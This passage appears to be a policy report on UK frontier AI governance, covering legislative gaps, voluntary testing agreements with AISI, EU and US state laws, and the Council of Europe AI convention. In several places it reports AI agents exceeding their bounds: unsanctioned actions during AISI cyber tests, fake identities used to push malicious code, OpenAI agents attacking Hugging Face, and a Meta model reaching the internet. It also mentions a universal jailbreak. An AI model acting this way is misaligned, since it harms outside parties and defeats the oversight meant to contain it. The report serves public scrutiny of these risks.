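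*Alex Sobel's amendment*, a proposed new clause, would have allowed regulations giving ministers a last-resort power to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, in an emergency. This power would have covered models in training, provided that the computers were in Britain. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that peers were still calling for an "AI kill switch" in September, which suggests that MPs had not put one in the bill.

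A developer that has become a critical supplier because of one model will usually be training the next. The regulations would determine whether inspectors could ask about the newer model. Since the bill exists to protect essential services, inspectors' powers would probably cover only the models those services use or are about to use.

### How many of the ten gaps are closed

The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth* are a useful checklist. The table assumes that the cyber bill passes with its AI clause and that ministers make regulations under it, which is generous to the government.

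| Gap | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Open | No statute sets a risk threshold for frontier models |
| Powers to get access to models | Partly closed | Inspection and testing, but only through the link to essential services |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Open | Ministers have promised support for verification but no duty to submit to it |
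| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Open | Nothing applies before a developer has a British customer |
| Safety evidence before release | Open | Ministers could require tests, but release would not depend on the results |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Partly closed | Essential services must report; developers might have to later |
| Power to stop a model | Partly closed | National security directions might stop an essential service using it, but not its general release |
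| Safeguards for irreversible release | Open | Nothing restricts the publication of an open-weight model on safety grounds |
| Liability and redress | Partly closed | Contract, negligence and data protection claims exist, but they are hard to apply to AI |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Partly closed | General employment law protects some disclosures by staff in Britain |

None of the gaps is fully closed. Five are partly closed, and three of those depend on a bill that had not passed by the end of November. The committee seems to have taken a similar view, because its list of missing powers, published a month after the government tabled the clause, still included access to models and incident reporting.

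Existing law partly closes two of the gaps, whistleblower protection and liability, but both still have problems. A Google DeepMind employee in London who reports a danger to health or safety has some protection under the Employment Rights Act 1996. The Act also protects workers who report a breach of a legal duty, but frontier developers have few safety duties to breach. It protects disclosures to certain listed regulators more readily than disclosures to the press, which helps little when frontier AI has no regulator. Someone harmed by an AI agent may not be able to find out whether the fault lay with the developer, the firm that built the agent or the company that used it. The human rights committee also raised concerns about the difficulty of identifying the cause of harm.

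The gap over internal use is probably the most serious, given AISI's warning that companies now use their best models for months before anyone outside sees them. The October clause does not address it. A British power to test models before release would also be worth having. In August the government seemed open to giving this testing, which is now voluntary, a legal basis, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), but by December Reynolds had rejected the idea.

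### The claim that Britain has already banned superintelligence

Narayan argued at the Labour conference that copyright law and a lack of energy and data centres already amount to a ban on superintelligence. Such a ban would fill most of these gaps, but the argument is wrong about the law in several ways. It is quite reasonable as a prediction, since nobody seems likely to train the world's most capable model in Britain soon.

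A shortage of electricity is a practical obstacle, not a legal rule, and the government is trying to end it. In January 2025 ministers accepted an action plan to create AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get quicker planning decisions and power connections, and to increase public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. If these policies succeed, they will remove one of the obstacles that Narayan relied on.

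The copyright argument is stronger. British law has an exception for copying works to analyse them by computer, but it covers only non-commercial research. A company that trains a commercial model in Britain on unlicensed books therefore risks being sued, and a court could order it to stop. But the books' copyright owners decide whether to sue and can agree to be paid instead, so this is not a ban, and the lawyer John Buyers was right to say that the minister had overstated the law. A developer with enough licensed, public-domain or machine-generated text could train a model of any power without infringing copyright.

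Copyright law also does little to keep models trained abroad out of the UK. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided in November 2025, the photo agency Getty dropped its main claim over training because there was no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. The High Court rejected the argument that the model was an infringing copy, because it did not store Getty's pictures. On that reasoning, offering British customers a superintelligent system trained in Texas on unlicensed work would not in itself infringe copyright.

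Existing UK law falls well short of the ban in ControlAI's draft bill. The bill also covers operation, so importing a system would not get round it, and its monitoring powers have no equivalent in copyright law. The government has reasons for opposing such a ban, which may or may not be wise or workable, but it cannot sensibly argue that the ban already exists.

### What the EU and three American states require

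Other governments have gone further than the UK in binding frontier developers. The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the EU market and imposes extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), described Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

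| Law | Main duties on the largest frontier developers | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; protect models from theft | Duties since August 2025; EU enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
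| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Broadly similar duties to the other two states, plus annual independent audits | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

The European law is the strongest. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The American laws rely mostly on disclosure, and their fines are small for the companies they cover. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York.

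British ministers could gain some stronger powers than California's officials have. The October clause would give officials a right to test models, which SB 53 does not, and a fine of 4% of turnover would be far larger than California's $1 million. But the British power would depend on whether an essential service used the model, while California's law applies to large frontier developers because of what they build and earn.

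The difference matters most for unreleased models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally and to send summaries to the state's emergency services office. The EU duty to assess systemic risks also covers risks that arise during development, but only if the model reaches the EU market. A developer in San Francisco has no duty to tell British officials about the risks of its internal models, and Britain has no right to see the summaries California receives.

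These laws also weaken Reynolds' objection to acting alone. A British Act that made large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents would follow California and New York, and companies that already comply there could send much of the same material to the British government. His objection is stronger against compulsory government testing before release, which none of the three states requires. The EU leaves routine testing to developers.

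## What the voluntary agreements with AI companies have delivered

Ministers say the UK already gets early access to the most powerful models without a law. In February 2026, Kanishka Narayan told MPs and peers that Britain enforces existing laws after a model's release and relies on AISI to work with developers before it. Narayan called this "an appropriate starting position", according to the transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee replied in November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

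Both views can be right, because AISI gets a lot of access but no company has to give it. The dispute is about what companies do when cooperating is against their interests. A company's willingness to share a model when it has nothing to lose is weak evidence of how it would act then.

### What the companies promised

At Bletchley in 2023, nine companies offered to let governments test their models before release, but they did not sign anything. Rishi Sunak, as chair, published a statement of what the session had agreed. It did not specify how far in advance testers would get a model or how closely they could examine it.

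The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are more demanding. Sixteen companies made them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, and to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing risks. But each company chooses its own thresholds and can withhold commercially sensitive details. Britain and South Korea, which announced the commitments, appointed nobody to check whether the companies kept them.

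The UK government then made separate agreements with three companies. Peter Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the first in February 2025, two days after the UK declined to sign the Paris declaration. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), Anthropic and the technology department agreed to continue researching AI's capabilities and security risks through the company's partnership with AISI. OpenAI promised even less that July. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), its work with AISI "may" grow to include a new programme for sharing technical information. OpenAI described the terms as "non-binding commitments to explore".

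Google DeepMind made the most specific promise. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months from December 2025, it agreed to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". None of the three memoranda mentions access before release, so "priority" access could begin a month before launch or on launch day.

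All three memoranda are voluntary and mostly about business. For example, Google DeepMind and the government agreed to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer, and OpenAI agreed to look at taking part in AI Growth Zones. The department that signed the memoranda oversaw AISI but also wanted these companies' investment and products, so it had a reason to avoid a public quarrel over access.

The newest promises began with King Charles III inviting AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, which runs conferences on international affairs, organised the confidential talks that followed and published ten Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that these include sharing AI's benefits fairly and keeping humans responsible for the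 most consequential decisions. Developers are also supposed to make models "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

Reports differ on whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) described participants from these companies and Amazon as contributors, and stated that the aim was not to prescribe a regulatory system. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) pointed out that critics could later quote the principles back at the companies. However, critics would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to be prudent.

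| Promise | Companies | Who checks | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing understanding, 2023 | Nine | AISI knows when a company refuses it a model, but need not tell the public | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16, later 20 | Companies report on themselves | Public criticism |
| UK memoranda, 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | The two parties | No legal remedy |
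| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | Several, including the three above | Nobody named | No penalty |

### What AISI has tested and what companies changed

The Bletchley understanding started badly. In May 2024, MPs on the science and technology committee expressed "major concern" that the institute could not access developers' future models, according to Research Professional News. Computer Weekly noted that the MPs were relying on reports in Politico, but the government did not publish a list of tests, which would have settled the matter.

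Access improved later that year. AISI and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings within weeks of each launch. By the end of 2025 AISI had evaluated more than 30 models, though not all of them before release. Google DeepMind gave it access to Gemini 3 before release. In January 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had also given AISI early access to their latest models. Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament.

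Narayan was more open in July, when he said in evidence to Parliament that AISI was getting recent core frontier models before deployment from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, as eWeek reported. Those are three of the most important developers, but his list did not include xAI or Meta, which also took part in the Bletchley testing session.

How much a tester can learn depends on the kind of access as well as its timing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the defence think tank RUSI, recommends that companies and governments agree on what they mean by black-box, grey-box and white-box access. A tester with black-box access can only send the model prompts and read its answers, much like a customer. White-box access lets a tester examine the model's internal workings, and grey-box access falls somewhere in between. In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI more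 access than a customer gets: prototypes of safeguards, versions of models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse.

AISI's findings have also led companies to fix weaknesses in their safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that some had led to engineering fixes. Anthropic said that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past a model's safeguards on many different requests, and that it had restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

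These are the companies' own accounts, and they had an interest in looking cooperative, but they admitted flaws in their own products and gave details specific enough to believe. This is what Narayan meant, in a comment quoted by Computer Weekly, by working with developers to find vulnerabilities and fix them "before they are widely used". However, the fixes were to safeguards around the models, and neither company described postponing a launch because of AISI. The accounts are good evidence that companies welcome useful bug reports, but much weaker evidence that they would accept unwelcome advice.

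Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) became more important in 2026 as models became better at hacking. In April, the institute found that Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, Reuters reported. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattacks, according to the institute. In May, Microsoft agreed to work with AISI on safeguards and on evaluating dangerous capabilities, according to the institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*. Companies were still volunteering to work with AISI when its findings had become quite alarming.

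From 25 to 28 July, AISI ran 122 cyber tests on agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to eWeek, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the companies' cyber safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, so ordinary customers should not expect the same behaviour. The tests show that a voluntary arrangement can provide deep access, and that government testers need their own containment rules. On 21 July, four days before AISI's tests began, OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

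### Late reports, weaker frameworks and a refusal

Outsiders can check the Seoul commitments more easily than they can check access to models, because companies promised to publish their frameworks. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, leaving eight of the 20 signatories without one. SaferAI, a French non-profit, then scored the twelve frameworks between 8% and 35% against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52%.

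These scores measure how good the frameworks are, not whether companies follow them, so a company could score poorly while keeping every promise in its framework. SaferAI's standard was also higher than anything the companies agreed to in Seoul. But the low scores suggest that the commitments left companies a lot of room to write undemanding rules for themselves.

Elon Musk's xAI has fallen short more clearly. It had only a draft ready by the Paris deadline, then missed its own date for the final version by about three months. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a safety report and published one the following month.

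Google DeepMind's record is more surprising, given its closeness to AISI. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, published a model card (a document describing a model and its testing) 22 days later, and added detailed safety results only on 28 April. Google told Time magazine that it had given AISI the model after release. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was fulfilling them. Both positions were arguable because the commitments set no deadline for reporting on a particular model. Within months, Google DeepMind had given AISI Gemini 3 before release and signed its memorandum, which *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) presented as an expanded partnership. Public pressure may have contributed to these steps, but nobody has shown that it did.

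A company can also weaken a framework without breaking it. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its protections stronger than the rival's. The revision is understandable, since one company's restraint does little good if a less careful one takes its customers. But the strength of OpenAI's commitment now depends partly on how its competitors behave, some of which never published a framework.

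The most important failure is Anthropic's refusal to give AISI its latest model before release, which City AM reported in September 2026. Only about two months earlier, Narayan had named Anthropic among the companies providing this access. Anthropic may have had reasons outside its control, such as the American export controls that had forced it to withdraw two models in June. The refusal did not obviously break the company's memorandum, which commits it to research collaboration but not to access before release. It did go against the Bletchley understanding, but that was only a summary of a meeting.

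Anthropic's refusal did not end voluntary cooperation with AISI. The institute was still testing OpenAI's newest models that autumn, and its directors' letter to Burnham contained detailed figures about work inside both companies. But Anthropic had been one of AISI's closest partners, so its refusal is hard to dismiss as the behaviour of an uncooperative company.

### The hearing of 13 October 2026

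MPs on the business committee heard from critics, companies and officials on the same afternoon. Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the industry's tolerance of risk as "catastrophically high". He said he had felt pressure to soften his public statements, and that OpenAI had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, said people inside the company resisted calling its technology "dangerous".

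If Adler and Kokotajlo are right, voluntary disclosure has a problem that better access to models would not solve. AISI can test a model, but it cannot ask about an internal forecast it has never heard of. However, their evidence is fairly old. Both left OpenAI in 2024, before the memoranda existed, and Adler acknowledged that the culture might have changed since. Outsiders would also find it hard to check Kokotajlo's account of unpublished research, which is an argument for protecting current employees who want to speak to officials.

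The companies sent policy staff to give evidence, according to the witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith, who was Sunak's chief of staff during the Bletchley summit. Google DeepMind sent Owen Larter, who co-wrote the announcement of its partnership with AISI. In September the committee had warned the companies that it might ask whether they accepted mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour by models and unauthorised replication.

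Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said afterwards that the hearing had revealed "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". In comments published by the committee, he also said senior officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when it would act. Byrne wants a law, so his account is not neutral. Disagreement among the companies would still matter, because a voluntary system depends on each company's own view of what it owes the public. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta could all act in good faith and still give AISI four different kinds of access.

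### What a legal duty would add and what it might cost

Guaranteed access is the clearest benefit, because a company could no longer decline to share a model, as Anthropic did. AISI could also plan its work. At present it depends on companies' goodwill to be invited back, which could make it reluctant to publish a harsh finding. Its reports on Mythos and its own failed tests suggest it has resisted this pressure so far.

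A duty to disclose incidents would help most with incidents that companies would prefer to keep quiet. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but another company had already noticed the break-in. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had reached the internet during a test and exploited a flaw in an outside service. If an agent escaped a test and did nothing visible, no victim would complain, and officials would learn about it only if the developer chose to tell them.

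A legal power to overrule companies would change the system the most. Suppose AISI finds, two days before a launch, that it can get past a model's safeguards on making a dangerous virus. The company thinks the method is too difficult for anyone to use and wants to go ahead. At present AISI can argue, warn ministers or publish its findings, but the company can launch anyway. With a legal power, a regulator could delay the launch until the company fixed the problem. The regulator would have to be right often enough to justify the delays, and the company would need a quick way to appeal.

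The case against a legal duty is that AISI might lose some of the cooperation it gets now. Companies currently show it unfinished safeguards, which is awkward for them but carries no legal risk. If the same evidence could lead to a fine, their lawyers would want to check each disclosure, and staff who now answer a tester's question in an afternoon might take a fortnight. A statute also has to define what a company must hand over. If it required only "access to the model", a company could provide black-box access and withhold the versions without safeguards.

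OpenAI has also pledged £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI act as people intend, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Such funding is useful for a research institute, but a regulator would be in a very uncomfortable position if it took money from a company it oversaw. That is a good reason to give enforcement to a separate body, as the business committee recommends.

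Law and voluntary cooperation can coexist. British airlines must report certain safety incidents to the aviation regulator, and since the 1980s their staff have also been able to report concerns confidentially to an independent scheme. Aviation has had decades to build trust in these arrangements, which frontier AI has not had. The government once expected to combine law and voluntary cooperation for AI. In its response to the science and technology committee's report, it planned to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen the institute's voluntary role with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

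The least disruptive law would therefore keep AISI's requests informal and let a separate regulator compel access only after a company had refused. Companies that already cooperate would notice little difference, so they would have less reason to become guarded. They would probably still be somewhat less candid, because they would know that AISI might pass a serious finding to the regulator.

### The record that would settle the dispute

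The government could answer much of this question by publishing what it already knows. For each major model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, AISI could report:

- the date it received the model and the date of release
- the type of access, including whether it could turn off safeguards
- whether it found a serious problem, and whether the company fixed it before release
- any refusal, with the company's reason

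AISI could publish the list without describing how to exploit a weakness. The list would need to include models that companies use only internally. Publishing it some weeks after each release would also address most of Narayan's objection to a running commentary.

The case for compulsory access would be fairly weak if, throughout 2027, all five companies gave AISI at least three weeks with every frontier model and one or two postponed a launch because of what AISI found. A second refusal by a major developer would make the case strong, particularly if the model turned out to be dangerous. Three weeks is an arbitrary figure, but AISI could say how much time its testers need. A company that offered two days would then find it harder to claim it was cooperating.

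Incidents are harder to count because nobody knows how many go unreported. Large developers must now send incident reports to California. As a partial check, British officials could ask the companies for copies and count how many of the incidents they already knew about. This would also help to distinguish goodwill from compliance with foreign law, since a company that shares its safety information in 2027 may only be sending Britain what California or Brussels already requires.

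## What signing the Council of Europe convention commits the UK to

Besides its voluntary agreements with companies, the UK has signed one AI treaty meant to bind governments. This is the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the European Union. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the UK signed that day. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that once in force the treaty would strengthen "our own domestic approach" to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*.

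Britain's signature is fair evidence that it accepts binding rules on public bodies' use of AI, but weak evidence that it accepts them for frontier developers, because a state could ratify the convention without giving OpenAI or Google DeepMind any new duty.

### The duties in the text

The convention places duties on states, which then decide what to require of anyone else. Each state must "adopt or maintain" measures that keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). The word "maintain" means that a state whose laws already do enough need not pass new ones. The measures can be legislative, administrative or of some other kind, and should be stricter where harm is more likely or more severe.

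Most of the principles are broad, such as respect for human dignity, equality and privacy, but the articles on remedies are more specific. Suppose a local council in the UK used an AI system to decide who got emergency housing, and the system wrongly turned a family away because of their ethnicity. Under these articles, the family would need a way to complain to an authority and enough information about the system to contest the decision. The council would do most of what this requires, though it might need documents from the developer.

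Article 16, on managing risk, is the part of the convention closest to frontier regulation. The table shows what Article 16 and some nearby articles would mean for a frontier developer.

| Subject | What a state must do | What a frontier developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release (Article 16) | Require tests before first use and after significant changes, "where appropriate" | Nothing, unless the state decides that testing is appropriate |
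| Risk records (Article 16) | Have measures that include monitoring and documenting risks | Probably keep some records, if the state applies the article to companies |
| Incident reporting | No specific duty | Nothing |
| Bans (Article 16) | Assess whether to ban or pause uses it considers incompatible with human rights | Nothing, unless the state decides on a ban |
| AI-generated content (Article 8) | Have adequate transparency rules, including on identifying such content | Possibly label what its models produce |
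| Chatbots (Article 15) | Seek to ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine | Possibly display a notice |
| Oversight (Article 26) | Choose one or more independent bodies to check compliance | Possibly answer a regulator's questions |

The words "where appropriate" leave governments a lot of discretion. One government could make every frontier developer hand over its models for a month of testing, while another could require tests only for software that courts use. Both could plausibly claim to comply, because the convention doesn't specify which tests to run, who should run them or what counts as a pass.

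The convention does not require companies to report incidents. States must share useful information about AI's effects with each other "as appropriate", including risks that arise in research or in the private sector. But governments can only share what they know, and the convention does not oblige developers to tell them anything.

A government could probably use the convention against dangerous capabilities. It covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and a model that helped someone start a pandemic would threaten the right to life. But the text doesn't require governments to read it this way, and British supporters of the convention have mostly had other harms in mind. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer, praised it in March 2025 for requiring governments to consider effects on society before deployment. He wished that the AI Security Institute took the same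 approach, according to Parallel Parliament's *European Convention on Human Rights* (2025).

### Private companies, national security and research

The largest choice left to governments is how to cover private companies. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, Article 3 requires a state to address the risks, either by applying the convention's main principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The full convention would apply to a firm running facial recognition for the Home Office, but if the same firm did so for a supermarket, Britain could rely on other measures, such as existing data protection law.

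Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, told the Lords in October 2024 that the United States had insisted on this choice. The science minister, Lord Vallance, replied that states had an obligation "to consider how private sector activities can be taken into account", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2024). That is weaker than the convention's text, under which a state "shall address" the risks from private companies but can decide how.

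A committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) regretted that the draft convention did not cover public and private bodies equally. It wanted the Assembly to call on member states to apply the convention fully to companies when ratifying it.

Each state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time. Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the principles and obligations to private companies. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. The EU will apply them to companies through its AI Act, which it had already passed. The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists only these three declarations in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Britain has made none, so it will have to make one when it ratifies. That declaration will show more about how it intends to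 treat companies than its signature did.

Whatever a state declares, the convention does not cover national defence, and the state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, provided they respect international law. AISI's work with the intelligence agencies might well be exempt, but a company's commercial model would not become exempt just because ministers thought it dangerous.

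The research exemption matters more for frontier AI. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Thousands of a company's own staff might work with a model every day for months before its release. If that does not count as making the model available for use, the convention would mostly not cover the stage that worries AISI's directors.

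The exception for risky testing could bring some of that stage back under the convention. OpenAI's agents were undergoing a test when they attacked Hugging Face. A similar attack could expose the private messages of people uninvolved in the test, so a government could reasonably treat such testing as covered. The government would still have to decide what to require of the developer. But neither Britain nor the United States, where OpenAI is based, has ratified the convention.

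### How other states would check

A state that joins must report on what it has done to apply the convention, first within two years and then periodically. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, made up of the states that have joined, which can recommend how to interpret and apply the convention and help to settle disputes. The Conference cannot fine a government or inspect a laboratory. The PACE committee put its hopes in the reports, peer pressure and a "dynamic interpretation" of the text, meaning that states might gradually interpret it more broadly.

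Domestic oversight may be more demanding. Article 26 requires oversight bodies to be independent and to have the powers, expertise and resources they need. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in September 2026 that no single British body coordinates AI regulation, and that people harmed by AI can find that no regulator covers their case. The convention doesn't require a single body, so ministers could give the task to existing ones, such as the data protection and equality regulators, but they would have to show that those regulators could do it properly.

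### Who has signed and who has ratified

The treaty took about two years to draft. According to Mobile World Live's *nations sign first legally binding ai treaty*, all 46 Council of Europe member states took part, along with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Japan and Australia. The Council adopted the text on 17 May 2024, when Rishi Sunak was prime minister. Labour won the election in July and signed the convention two months later, having done almost none of the negotiating.

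As of 15 May 2026, Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified. According to CADE Project's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*, the EU's ratification gave the convention more political and legal weight. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, including at least three by member states.

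No individual EU country has signed the convention, which leaves 15 Council of Europe member states that have signed and could provide the three ratifications required from members. Britain has by far the largest economy of the 15. The convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification. If the fifth came on 10 March 2027, for example, the convention would take effect on 1 July, four months before the Manchester summit.

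### What Britain owes in the meantime

Before it ratifies a treaty, a signatory's one obligation is to do nothing that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This rule comes from Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement that the UK has joined. For example, if two countries signed a treaty to return stolen paintings, neither could burn the paintings before ratifying.

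It is harder to think of an equivalent for AI. An Act that stopped people from challenging any decision made by AI might qualify. Leaving the frontier AI bill unwritten would not, because Article 18 forbids acts that would defeat a treaty's purpose but does not require a state to start carrying out the treaty or to ratify it by a deadline.

A state can end even this obligation by making clear that it does not intend to join. The United States did so in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which it had signed less than two years earlier. The Trump administration could do the same with the Framework Convention, which the United States signed under President Biden.

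### The route to ratification

Before ratification, officials would compare the convention article by article with British law, which already covers much of it. The Human Rights Act binds public authorities, the Equality Act forbids discrimination by employers and businesses, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets conditions for automated decisions.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which later called for an AI bill, found some weak points when it questioned Kanishka Narayan in February 2026. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, pointed out that the Human Rights Act does not apply to private companies. Narayan replied that equality law does, particularly for employers. Chakrabarti then asked which regulators could block an AI system before deployment. The only example Narayan gave was the conditions on automated decisions, according to the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence*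 (2026).

Britain might be able to ratify the convention without a way to block AI systems, since the convention calls for testing only where appropriate. Ministers might decide that Britain needed no new law, or only a few regulations. *The Law and AI*, an account of the government's plans by the law firm Edwin Coe, predicted that the government would build on existing laws, with the help of regulators, local authorities and the devolved governments, and also legislate further on AI. If Britain needed an Act, Parliament would normally pass it before ratification.

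Ministers would then lay the treaty before Parliament with an explanatory memorandum, as the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires. They can ratify it after 21 sitting days if neither House has voted against it. Only days when both Houses sit count, so this takes five or six weeks outside the holidays. Neither House has to hold a vote, and neither can amend the treaty.

If the Commons votes against ratification, a minister can explain why it should still go ahead, which starts another 21 sitting days. The Commons can in theory block ratification indefinitely by repeating the vote. If only the Lords object, the minister can ratify after giving reasons. The UK's last step is to deposit a formal document with the Council of Europe, together with the declaration on private companies.

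Labour's majority should make the parliamentary stage easy. Preparation could take much longer, and the 2010 Act sets no time limit for it.

### What ministers have said about timing

In the exchanges on record, ministers have never given Parliament a date for bringing the treaty forward. In October 2024 Lord Vallance promised to do so "in the usual way" but warned that it would not happen overnight. In March 2025 Lord Clement-Jones asked for an implementation plan. He quoted a report in which the Ministry of Justice had promised that existing laws would be "enhanced" after ratification, without identifying which ones.

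Clement-Jones asked again on 3 February 2026, this time for a date. Lord Leong, answering for the government, spoke about Britain's work with the G7, the G20 and other international bodies but did not mention ratification, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026).

Narayan gave a fuller answer three weeks later. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked him what stood in the way of ratification. Narayan said he saw "no significant obstacles" but called the necessary work "pretty extensive". When Swayne asked how Britain would cover the whole private sector, Narayan said it was "still an open question" whether the scope would extend that far.

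Both parts of this answer could be true, but each raises a different problem. If the convention mostly restates rights that Britain already protects, 17 months was a long time to spend checking it. If the work was extensive, the most likely reason is that ministers had not decided what to do about private companies, which is the only part that matters for frontier AI.

### How much the signature is worth

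There is a reasonable case for taking the signature seriously. Britain helped negotiate the first binding treaty on AI, and Labour, which had inherited the text, signed it on the first day rather than spending a year reviewing it. If it became a party, Britain would have to give people a remedy when AI violated their rights, maintain independent oversight and report regularly to other governments. In January 2026 Baroness Lloyd was still defending the convention in the Lords as an attempt to set "a clear international baseline".

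Ministers have mostly argued for the convention by saying it would change little. Lord Vallance told peers that it created no new human rights and could work without "new red tape". In a written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026), Baroness Lloyd said that Britain already complies with its human rights obligations. She was answering a wider question about technology, but a minister could use the same argument to justify ratifying without an Act. Signing in September 2024 was also easier to explain than staying out, because the United States and the EU signed on the same day.

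Ministers also kept the convention separate from the frontier AI bill. In October 2024, when the bill was still government policy, the Liberal Democrat Earl Russell asked whether the bill would implement the convention, and Lord Vallance replied that it was "a different proposition". The government therefore did not present its signature as a first step towards binding rules for frontier developers, and other countries have little reason to treat it as one now.

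The delay in ratifying since then is weaker evidence against Britain than it may seem, because nineteen other signatories had not ratified either, including Norway, which had already promised to apply the convention to companies. The EU ratified first partly because it already had a suitable law.

### What ratification would show

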